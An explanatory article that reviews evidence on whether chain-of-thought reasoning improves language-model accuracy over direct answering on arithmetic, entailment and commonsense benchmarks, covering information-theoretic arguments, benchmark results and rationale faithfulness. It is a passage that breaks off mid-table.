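# Does chain-of-thought reasoning add anything to answering directly? Evidence from arithmetic, entailment and commonsense benchmarks

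## What is being compared, and what would "adding information" mean?

A large language model is a program that extends a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A user can ask the model a question and get the answer straight away, or let it write out some reasoning first. A rationale is any text, written by a person or a model, that gives reasons or intermediate steps for an answer. A chain of thought (CoT) is a rationale that a model writes before its own answer.

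*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the largest models at the time wrote out chains of thought when the prompt contained a few worked examples, and that they then did better on a range of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without any examples, and many of these models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Reasoning takes more time and costs the user more money, because the model must generate every token of it. People also tend to read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, which is a separate claim and may be false.

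### The two procedures

Write x for the question, y for an answer and r for a rationale, and let q stand for the probabilities that the model computes. In direct answering the model goes from x to an answer at once, using q(y|x). With a chain of thought it first samples a rationale from q(r|x), and then answers from q(y|x,r), with both the question and its own rationale in view. Over many samples, its chance of ending on y is

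Σ_r q(r|x) · q(y|x,r),

an average over all the rationales it might have written. If the model's probabilities for x, r and y all came from one consistent joint distribution, this average would equal q(y|x) and the two procedures would do equally well. Real models carry no such guarantee. The gain is the accuracy with a chain of thought minus the accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points: a model that gets 60% of a benchmark right directly and 75% with a chain of thought has a gain of 15 points.

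Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when its demonstrations contain only questions and answers. When the demonstrations also spell out the steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

Much of the evidence comes from three kinds of benchmark. For entailment, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For everyday knowledge, *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 questions written by crowd workers, with five options each. For arithmetic, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes GSM8K as a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations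 each. The table gives one item from each benchmark in condensed wording, with the correct answer in both formats.

| Benchmark | Question | Direct answer | Rationale, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | The premise is that an adult in black holds a stick. The hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. | Contradiction | Holding a stick takes hands, so the adult is not empty-handed. Contradiction. |
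| CommonsenseQA | Sammy wants to go where the people are. Race track, populated areas, desert, apartment or roadblock? | Populated areas | It must be a place with a lot of people. The other four don't have many; populated areas do. Populated areas. |
| GSM8K | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many in all? | 72 | 48 / 2 = 24 in May, and 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72. |

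The order matters. Camburu and colleagues built systems of both kinds: predict-then-explain, where the label comes first and the explanation follows, and explain-then-predict, where the explanation comes first. A rationale that follows the answer cannot have changed it. A rationale that precedes the answer can, though nothing forces it to. (In their explain-then-predict system the component that chose the label saw only the explanation. A model with a chain of thought still has the question in front of it.)

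### Three senses of "adds information"

People who say that a chain of thought adds information, or fails to, may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean the gain, which depends on both the model and the benchmark. The same rationale that helps a weak model answer an item correctly may do nothing for a strong model that already got it right.

They may mean the usable information in the text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this as how much a text improves the best predictions that a given class of predictors can make. The measure is defined for a text and a class of predictors, so the text need not come from the model that reads it.

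Or they may mean what a human reader learns. The e-SNLI rationale in the table shows a reader that holding something conflicts with being empty-handed. The Natalia rationale lets a reader check the sum. The Sammy rationale adds little to what an adult already knows. A good explanation written after the answer can teach a reader a great deal, although it can't affect accuracy because the answer has already been given.

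### Why an ideal predictor gains nothing

There is a short argument that a chain of thought cannot contain anything new about the answer. It concerns an ideal predictor, one with unlimited computing power and the true probability p(y|x) of every answer to every question. Capital letters stand for the random quantities: X for the question, Y for the correct answer, R for the rationale. Conditional mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from seeing R when X is already in hand:

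I(Y;R|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,R),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The model is fixed, and it writes the rationale from the question and some random numbers U that pick each token. So R is a function of X and U, and U has no connection with the correct answer.
2. Hold the question at x. Only U can now make the rationale vary, so a given rationale is equally likely whichever answer is correct: p(r|x,y) = p(r|x).
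3. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x,r) = p(y|x) · p(r|x,y) / p(r|x). The last two terms cancel and leave p(y|x).
4. The uncertainty about the answer is therefore the same with the rationale as without it. H(Y|X,R) = H(Y|X), and I(Y;R|X) = 0.

This is closely related to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Xu and colleagues state it as I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), meaning that no function t of the data X has more mutual information with Y than X does. In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) prove the conditional version for chains of thought, although their target is a student's misconception rather than the answer to a question. A student who writes −4 for (−2)² may have read it as −(2²), or may have multiplied −2 by 2. A model given only the −4 cannot find out which by reasoning longer. Xu and Yu withdrew the preprint's experimental tables, but the proof does not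 depend on them.

The conclusion is even stronger for arithmetic, because the question determines the answer. H(Y|X) is therefore already zero, and no text from any source could lower it.

The argument partly depends on the word "fixed" in step 1. A model's weights store a great deal from its training data, and an observer without those facts could learn some of them from its output. The argument holds because the ideal predictor already has all the facts and can do any calculation.

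### Why a limited predictor can still profit

No real model is an ideal predictor. Suppose a model must answer 17 × 24, which is 408, immediately. It gives 408 a probability of 0.25 and 418 a probability of 0.35, and spreads the rest over other numbers. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) If it outputs its most likely answer, it is wrong. If the text "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" is added after the question, the same model only has to add 340 and 68, and it gives 408 a probability of 0.98. The surprisal of the right answer, which is −log₂ of its probability, falls from 2 bits to about 0.03. The ideal predictor gives 408 a probability of 1 with or without the added text.

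The full procedure's accuracy is somewhat below 0.98, because the model has to write the partial products itself. Suppose it gets both right in 90% of its samples and never reaches 408 in the others. It then ends on 408 in about 88% of samples (0.90 × 0.98). That is still far above 25%, even though the model received no information from outside.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the general point with encryption. Given a known public key and unlimited computation, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the target of a prediction. Anyone with limited computation will predict far better from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information but no information in the classical sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from data, which "can only make existing information more usable".

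In multiplication, the model lacks computation. It can also lack the right kind of training data, and *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes the benefit of chain-of-thought to this. Its example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopaedia pages on countries name the capital, and pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on France rarely describes the climate of Paris. A model trained on such text has good estimates of the capital given the country and the climate given the city, but a poor estimate of the climate given the country. Stating "Paris" first lets the model use the two good estimates instead of the poor one. In symbols, if A and C are independent given B, then P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) · P(B|A).

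They prove that this helps in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. Under the training objective they assume, the direct estimate for two distant variables is a uniform guess, because the model never saw the two together. The estimate that goes through the intermediate variables is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess, so it is closer to the truth. In a made-up example with two possible values and a true probability of 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.4. A mixture with 80% of its weight on the true probability gives 0.82, which is off by 0.08.

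Prystawski and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables. Intermediate steps improved the estimates only when each training sample covered a local neighbourhood of strongly related variables. The result establishes a mechanism that can produce a gain, but because the data were synthetic, it does not show how much of the gain on GSM8K or CommonsenseQA comes from that mechanism.

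*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) defines the utility of a reasoning chain for an ideal predictor but measures it with a limited one. It defines utility as the conditional mutual information between chain and answer given the question, which is zero for a chain that a fixed model generated from the question alone. The experiments instead measure how the uncertainty of one particular model, Qwen3-8B, changes as it processes chains from two other models. This uncertainty falls steadily along chains that end in correct answers.

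### Texts that escape the argument

Step 1 requires that the rationale come only from the question and unrelated noise. Human-written rationales usually don't meet this requirement. Camburu and colleagues showed their annotators the correct label and then asked for an explanation, so R depends on Y as well as on X, and the cancellation in step 3 no longer happens. The dependence is strong. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the explanation alone, and it was right on 96.83% of the test set.

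Some of that may come from phrasing, because annotators used templates such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs. The researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten to remove these templates. Even an annotator who had not seen the label would add a judgement that the question alone does not determine. Because people also supplied the labels, that judgement could reduce uncertainty about the labels.

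A rationale that a model writes after seeing the answer can add information, just as a human-written one can. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies ways to limit what such rationales reveal about the answer.

Retrieved text can add information because it comes from a source outside the question and the model. Talmor and colleagues ran a web search for every question joined to each of its five candidate answers, and kept the first 100 snippets from each search, or 500 per question. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that I(X;Y) ≤ I((X,C);Y), meaning that a question X together with extra context C has at least as much information about the answer Y as the question alone. The best possible performance with the context is therefore at least as high as without it, but an actual model may not perform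 any better. The best baseline that Talmor and colleagues report, at 55.9% accuracy, did not use the snippets.

The argument therefore still applies to a model that calls a calculator during its chain of thought, since the calculator's output is also a function of the question, but not to one that runs a web search.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects the process that produced the answer. It relates a text to the workings of a model, whereas information in the senses above relates a text to an answer or to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Both differ from correctness. A rationale is correct if its statements are true and support the right answer.

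The multiplication example shows how these properties differ. If a model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408", the text is correct and plausible. It is also faithful if the model got its answer by adding the two partial products. If the model had 408 stored from training and would have given that answer whatever steps it wrote, the same text is unfaithful. If the model instead writes "17 × 4 = 58" and answers 398 because of that slip, the rationale is incorrect but faithful.

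Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also reject correct answers as a guide, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should reflect what went wrong. Even usefulness to the reader can mislead. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights would reflect nothing about how the system decided.

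They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful explanations are, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations in general, before chains of thought came into wide use. A chain of thought has an advantage over the explanations they mostly discuss because it comes before the answer and so can be part of the process that produces it. Wei and colleagues called it an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but granted that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open problem. Researchers still cannot observe the process directly, so they rely on proxies, such as altering the text and checking how the answer responds. *Enhancing Understanding of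 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

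## How large is the gain on arithmetic, and is it confined to symbolic problems?

Chain-of-thought prompting first produced large gains on arithmetic word problems. Wei and colleagues tested it on GSM8K and four other sets of problems: SVAMP and ASDiv, whose problems vary in structure and type; AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra problems; and MAWPS, which combines four subsets of different difficulty. They wrote out solutions to eight example problems and placed these before each test question, except on AQuA, where they used four examples from its training set. In the direct-answering condition, they left the steps out of the examples. They did not train the models further.

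Their largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
| MAWPS | 79.2 | 93.3 | 14.1 |
| AQuA | 25.2 | 35.8 | 10.6 |
| SVAMP | 69.4 | 79.0 | 9.6 |
| ASDiv | 72.1 | 73.9 | 1.8 |

Writing out the steps tripled PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K and raised it above the previous record of 55%, held by a fine-tuned GPT-3. On ASDiv, the same model with the same eight examples gained less than 2 points.

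### Problem length and model size

The subsets of MAWPS help explain this spread. PaLM 540B got 94.1% of the one-operation problems in SingleOp right with or without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell slightly on AddSub, from 93.9% to 91.9%, and rose on SingleEq, from 86.5% to 92.3%. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, it rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. The MAWPS score is the average of the four subsets, so MultiArith accounts for over 90% of the gain.

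Easy problems also leave little room for improvement, since a model that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points. But room for improvement doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the model also has to be able to write correct steps. On AQuA, PaLM 540B scored 25.2% when answering directly, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and a chain of thought added only 10.6 points.

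In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chains of thought lowered the accuracy of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These models often wrote fluent but illogical steps, or never reached a final answer. On GSM8K, the version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 4.9% when answering directly and 4.1% with a chain of thought. The version with 62 billion parameters improved from 9.6% to 29.9%.

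They also read 45 mistakes by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model misunderstood the question in 20 and left out a step in 18. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest model converted the wire's length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

A chain of steps usually succeeds only if every step is right, so a moderate improvement in each step can produce a large improvement in the final answer. Suppose a problem takes four steps and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve 13% of these problems (0.6⁴), and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 81% (0.95⁴). These rates are invented, but they show how a gain can be near zero at one model size and large at the next.

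### Which other tasks gain

Wei and colleagues found large gains on some artificial tasks too. PaLM 540B's accuracy at joining the last letters of two names, for instance, rose from 7.6% to almost 100%. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) later found in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that the gain comes mainly from mathematical and other symbolic problems. They were testing a conclusion many people had drawn, that writing out steps should help with almost any question that takes reasoning.

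They call a problem symbolic if there is a natural, widely agreed formal system for solving it. The multiplication 12 × 4 is symbolic. A CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, because there is no standard way to formalise it, though someone could. They treat the distinction as a spectrum and place MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries told in ordinary prose, in the middle. The mysteries follow a formal rule (the murderer is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity), but a solver needs common sense to work out which facts satisfy it.

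They first gathered results from other people's papers, searching all 4,642 from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one for each method. They left out systems that call external tools and methods that sample several chains of thought for one question.

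The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Mean accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9% across these three categories, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across all the others. The paper does not count even that 0.7-point gain as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair test would give both methods the same amount. Researchers probably tend to try chains of thought where they expect them to help, which would inflate the published gains.

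Some tasks outside the three categories also showed large gains, and most of these had a symbolic part. One task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, is about navigation but mostly requires counting steps. Each moral scenarios item in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, contains two independent questions, so the model has to combine two answers. A few exceptions had no such explanation, including a test of how well models state their own confidence.

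Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama. They prompted the models either to think step by step or to give the answer immediately. In the second case they checked that the answer came early in the output, because a model might write out its steps anyway. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over all the models.

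| Kind of task | Examples | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | FOLIO, ContextHub | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law school admission questions | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, PIQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The largest gains for a single model were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. On CommonsenseQA the average fell from 79.2% to 77.9%, and nine of the 14 models did worse with a chain of thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly changed the pattern. Four ways of asking Llama 3.1 8B for a chain of thought also gave similar results.

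The mathematical row probably understates the gain on mathematics. It includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which every model scored between 18% and 28% with either method. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so GPQA could hardly have shown a gain. If the row weights its four datasets equally, the gain on the other three averages about 37 points.

Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.8 points on the mathematical datasets, from 16.0% to 47.8%. It is about the same size as the smallest PaLM, which had gained nothing on GSM8K two years earlier. The size at which chains of thought start to help therefore depends heavily on training.

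### The equals sign in MMLU

The gains on the knowledge datasets also seem to come mostly from symbolic questions. With a chain of thought, the 14 models gained an average of 3.2 points on MMLU and 10.3 on MMLU Pro, a harder version. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from the group with an equals sign. In the other group, direct answering did almost as well as a chain of thought.

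A small group of questions can account for the whole gain on a benchmark. If chain-of-thought reasoning raises the score by 30 points on the 10% of questions that involve calculation and does not change it on the rest, the overall score rises by 3 points. That total could be misread as a small benefit on factual questions in general.

However, the equals sign is only a rough marker. The model may calculate when the question doesn't require it, so the split depends partly on the model's response and not only on the question. The split also can't separate the effect of calculating from the effects of other differences between the two groups of questions. Sprague and colleagues looked for features that would predict a gain on the non-mathematical questions and found none.

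### Exceptions in both directions

Chain of thought did help on some problems written in plain prose. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6% on MuSR's murder mysteries and from 45.3% to 67.6% on its questions about where objects are. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with a hidden intermediate step. For example, to answer whether a pear would sink in water, a model needs to consider how dense a pear is. Chain of thought raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on StrategyQA from 65.0% to 73.4% but slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

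Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gains in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories could be due to chance. Because they made 182 comparisons (14 models on 13 datasets), they used a very strict significance threshold of p < 0.00027, and 59 comparisons (about 32%) passed. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, where calculation explains most of the gain. But ten models also had significant gains on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, which is too many to attribute to chance.

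Chain of thought also doesn't help with every multi-step problem. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine several facts in a fixed order, and the models showed no overall improvement on them. Sprague and colleagues argue that a chain of thought helps when carrying out the steps takes a lot of tracking and computation. The steps in a MuSiQue question are easy once the model has the facts. This explanation fits the evidence better than a strict division into symbolic and non-symbolic problems, since some stories also require a reader to keep track of many details.

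### Planning and execution

To test this explanation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from executing it. In one GSM8K problem, a character says there were 48 people, and another replies that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means working out that the true number is 48 divided by 1.2, and execution means doing the division to get 40.

The experiments used GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers called GSM8K-Hard, and two sets of logic problems. The model answered directly, used an ordinary chain of thought, or followed one of three procedures that began with writing a formal plan. The plan was a Python program for arithmetic and a set of logical formulas for logic. After writing it, the model either gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan step by step in text, or passed it to an external program that computed the answer.

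Across many datasets and models, a model with a plan did noticeably worse when it answered immediately than when it wrote out the steps, especially on the datasets with the most mathematics. Writing a plan accounted for only a minority of the gain. The external program did better than writing out the steps in most settings, even though the researchers marked an arithmetic answer wrong whenever the program could not read the plan. They call the chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such a program. It is less reliable at calculation, but it also works when no suitable program exists.

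In an earlier study, Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the sums in PaLM 540B's chains of thought, and accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. The gain was small because the model had already split the calculations into small sums, which it rarely gets wrong. Its remaining errors must have come mostly from misunderstood questions and missing steps, which a calculator can't repair. This result is consistent with the importance of execution if breaking up the calculation provides most of the gain over direct answering, while mistakes in understanding and planning limit how high accuracy can go.

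### Why written steps help with long calculations

The standard explanation starts from how a language model produces a token. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks built from a fixed stack of layers, and they pass their input through the stack once to produce each token. Each layer can do many operations at the same time, but an operation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can do before it outputs a token, and this limit is the same for 2 + 2 as for a long word problem.

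Writing out steps gets around the limit because each intermediate result becomes part of the input, and the model can use it from the first layer onwards when it produces the next token. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can do at most three dependent calculations in one pass, and a problem takes eight. If the model writes down its result after three calculations and again after six, it can finish in the third pass. In a real model, one calculation may take several layers. Sprague and colleagues cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Liu and colleagues, which they take to show that chains of thought fundamentally extend what transformers can do.

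This explains why accuracy rose so much more on MultiArith than on SingleOp. Extra passes alone do not seem to be enough, since Wei and colleagues found no benefit when the model wrote dots instead of the steps.

The number of steps a person would write is only a rough guide to how many a model needs. Wei and colleagues had models read about people who either flip a coin or leave it alone, then say whether it is still heads up. A person might follow the coin from one flip to the next, but a model can count all the flips at once, because the answer depends only on whether their number is odd or even. Whether a model needs written steps for the same question can also depend on the model. PaLM 540B could solve the two-person version directly, while LaMDA, another Google model with 137 billion parameters, was at chance when it answered directly (49.0%) and reached 99.6% with a chain of thought.

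### Splitting one hard choice into several easy ones

A second explanation concerns what a model can learn from limited data. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among m possible answers. They represent each question as a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is the number of independent ways questions differ. The model learns from D training examples, divided equally among the answers. They derive a limit on the model's error as follows.

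1. Each answer has D/m training examples. The more answers there are, the fewer examples each one has, and the further a new question tends to be from the nearest example with the same answer. This distance grows in proportion to (D/m)^(−1/d).
2. With more answers, the regions of the space that belong to different answers also lie closer together. The model's output must therefore change more quickly from one point to the next, at a rate that grows with m^(1/d).
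3. The error is at most proportional to the distance times the rate, which gives m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d).

Now suppose that a question has N possible answers and that the model reaches one of them through a series of smaller choices, with m₁ options at the first step, m₂ at the second and so on. If each path leads to a different answer, the numbers of options multiply to N. The errors only add up, because the chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the chances of going wrong at each step. Leaving out the factors that both methods share, the comparison is between

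N^(2/d) for direct answering, and m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … for a chain of thought.

If d is 2 and there are 1,000 possible answers, direct answering has a value of 1,000, while three choices among ten options have a value of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With few possible answers, direct answering can have the lower value. If d is 4 and there are four answers, direct answering has a value of 2 and two choices between two options have a value of about 2.8, so the steps add more opportunities for error than they remove.

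The theory also implies a best length for a chain of thought. The error is lowest when every step has e^(d/2) options, which takes (2/d) · ln N steps, and further steps increase it. Nadgir and colleagues found such a best length when they trained small transformers on artificial problems. They also used prompts to vary how long Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Errors were lowest at intermediate lengths. They say this does not prove that a best length exists for large models in general.

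The derivation gives an upper limit on the error of direct answering, but the comparison treats that limit as the actual error, so the real advantage of a chain of thought could be smaller than the formula implies. The theory also assumes that questions with the same answer lie together in one region of the space. Grouping image categories at random broke this assumption, and the error no longer followed the growth the formula predicts as the number of groups increased. The coin problem probably breaks the same assumption, because one extra flip reverses the answer. That may be why LaMDA gained 50 points on a question with only two possible answers.

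The two explanations differ on what more training data would do. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, the error of direct answering falls towards zero as training examples increase, so a model with enough data would not need a chain of thought. In the other explanation, the calculation has too many dependent operations for one pass, and more data will not remove that limit, although it may help the model find a shortcut. Prystawski and colleagues' experiments on artificial networks support a third explanation, that the model has rarely seen the question and its answer together in training. All three could contribute to the gain on GSM8K, and the benchmark results so far don't show how much each contributes.

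### Newer models without written steps

Among the models that Sprague and colleagues tested, a chain of thought improved mathematics scores most for those that could write good steps but still needed them. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which had the lowest direct scores, gained only 7.9 and 18.0 points. Nine models in the middle gained between 28.5 and 37.6 points. The three with the highest direct scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could do more of the mathematics in a single pass and gained between 20.3 and 26.8 points.

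With a chain of thought, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well, at 59.7% and 59.0%. When they had to answer immediately, GPT-4o Mini scored 22.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38.7%. So the gain from a chain of thought had already shrunk for the best models of 2024, though it was still over 20 points.

It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed further since then, because many recent comparisons let the model write steps in both conditions. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares long reasoning with a "NoThinking" setting, using a smaller model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy was 85.7% with thinking and 72.7% without it on GSM8K, 83.8% and 68.6% on MATH-500, and 33.3% and 20.0% on the 2025 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. But the model still wrote an average of 261 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 6,614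 on AIME in the NoThinking setting. The differences of 13 to 15 points therefore measure the gain from longer reasoning over shorter reasoning, and the gap between reasoning and an immediate answer could be much larger.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting makes little difference on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B scores 78.8% with the standard prompt and 82.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt, and Qwen2.5-14B scores 90.8% and 90.1%. But in Sprague and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model averaged only 16.0% on mathematics when it had to answer immediately. Their mathematical datasets include harder problems than GSM8K, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. More probably, the models also wrote out their steps under the standard prompt, as many recent models do by default on reasoning problems. If so, the small difference between prompts shows only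 that asking for a chain of thought adds little when the model would write one anyway.

Nadgir and colleagues told a recent model, Qwen3-32B, to output only the answer to GSM8K problems and measured the entropy of its first token. The model was about as uncertain about this token as about the next word in ordinary encyclopaedia text, and far more uncertain than it was, on average, about the next token in written solutions to the problems. This suggests that even grade-school problems leave a capable recent model uncertain when it can't write out the steps. Entropy doesn't measure accuracy, however, because a model can be uncertain and still give the right answer most often.

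## Does a rationale help a model judge whether one sentence follows from another?

Some models have done much worse on entailment problems after writing a rationale. A gain near zero would have been unsurprising, because Sprague and colleagues found almost no average gain outside mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks. Written steps should also help less with entailment than with arithmetic, since an entailment problem usually has only three possible answers, the prompt contains all the relevant text, and a single observation often settles the answer. For example, one e-SNLI premise describes a woman in a wheelchair following a toddler past a bench, and the hypothesis is that the toddler is walking near his grandmother. The answer is neutral because the woman may not be his grandmother.

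Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested OPT (175 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models (GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002) on 250 e-SNLI items. Each prompt began with 32 solved examples. For direct answering, the examples had only labels. For explain-then-predict, each example also had a human explanation before its label, and for predict-then-explain, the explanation came after the label. Because results depend on which examples the prompt contains, they used five sets of examples for InstructGPT and three for each of the other models. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across sets.

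| Model | Direct answering | Explain-then-predict | Predict-then-explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 ± 3.8 | 39.3 ± 7.8 | 43.4 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 ± 5.7 | 40.4 ± 4.5 | 48.7 ± 2.4 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 ± 2.0 | 41.8 ± 2.5 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 75.6 ± 7.6 | 69.4 ± 5.0 |

InstructGPT lost 15 points when it explained before answering, far more than its scores varied between sets of examples. The other changes are less certain. OPT and GPT-3 lost 3 to 5 points, which is within their normal variation. Text-davinci-002 gained 6.5 points, but its explain-then-predict scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 across only three sets of examples. (The paper's prose gives 56.8 and 59.4 as question-answering scores, but its table shows they are from e-SNLI.)

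In predict-then-explain, the model writes its explanation after choosing the label, so the explanation can't change the label. Any difference from direct answering must therefore come from the human explanations in the examples, which seem to have helped InstructGPT slightly. Its accuracy fell only when it had to write an explanation before choosing a label. Human explanations in e-SNLI contain plenty of usable information about the label, since Camburu and colleagues' network could guess the label from the explanation alone. InstructGPT evidently couldn't write explanations that were as useful.

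The same model did gain on questions that require combining two facts. Ye and Durrett made a synthetic test that gives statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then asks who hangs out with a student. Explaining before answering raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 54.8% to 58.5% and text-davinci-002's from 72.0% to 86.9%, but lowered OPT's from 40.5% to 29.6%. On a difficult version of HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two paragraphs, all four models gained between 2.9 and 5.0 points.

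### Explanations that support wrong answers

Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations. They called an explanation consistent if a reader would take it to support the model's answer, and factual if it agreed with the text in the prompt. On e-SNLI they rated only consistency, because the explanations often rely on common sense that the prompt can neither confirm nor contradict. They rated only the explanations that InstructGPT wrote after answering, because its accuracy was poor when it explained first.

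Of these explanations, 98.8% were consistent with the label, but only 62.0% of the labels were correct. At least 36.8% of the items therefore had a wrong label and an explanation consistent with it. A reader who checked only for consistency would have missed nearly all of the errors.

On the synthetic questions, the researchers could automatically check whether an explanation was factual, meaning true to the text, and consistent, meaning that the answer followed from it. When InstructGPT explained before answering rather than after, its explanations were more often factual (72.8% compared with 51.6%) but less often consistent (64.8% compared with 95.2%).

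A false explanation can be a sign that the answer is wrong. In predict-then-explain on the synthetic questions, judging an answer right if its explanation was factual and wrong if it was not was accurate 89.6% of the time. Ye and Durrett therefore rejected any of InstructGPT's five most likely answers that had a false explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For e-SNLI, they trained a small program to adjust the model's label probabilities according to how many words the explanation shared with the premise. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy reached 68.5%, compared with 65.4% for a program that used the probabilities alone. So an explanation written after the answer can improve accuracy if another program can use it to change the answer.

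### Voting over 40 rationales

InstructGPT was a weak model on e-SNLI, but stronger ones also lost accuracy. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM 540B on e-SNLI and three other entailment benchmarks. RTE is a small, older collection. MNLI covers many genres of writing and has two test sets, one from the same genres as its training data ("matched") and one from other genres ("mismatched"). ANLI contains items that people wrote to fool earlier models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty.

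Each method used the same solved examples, with the rationales removed for direct answering. Another method, self-consistency, has the model write 40 chains of thought with some randomness and uses the most common answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Direct answering | One chain of thought | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
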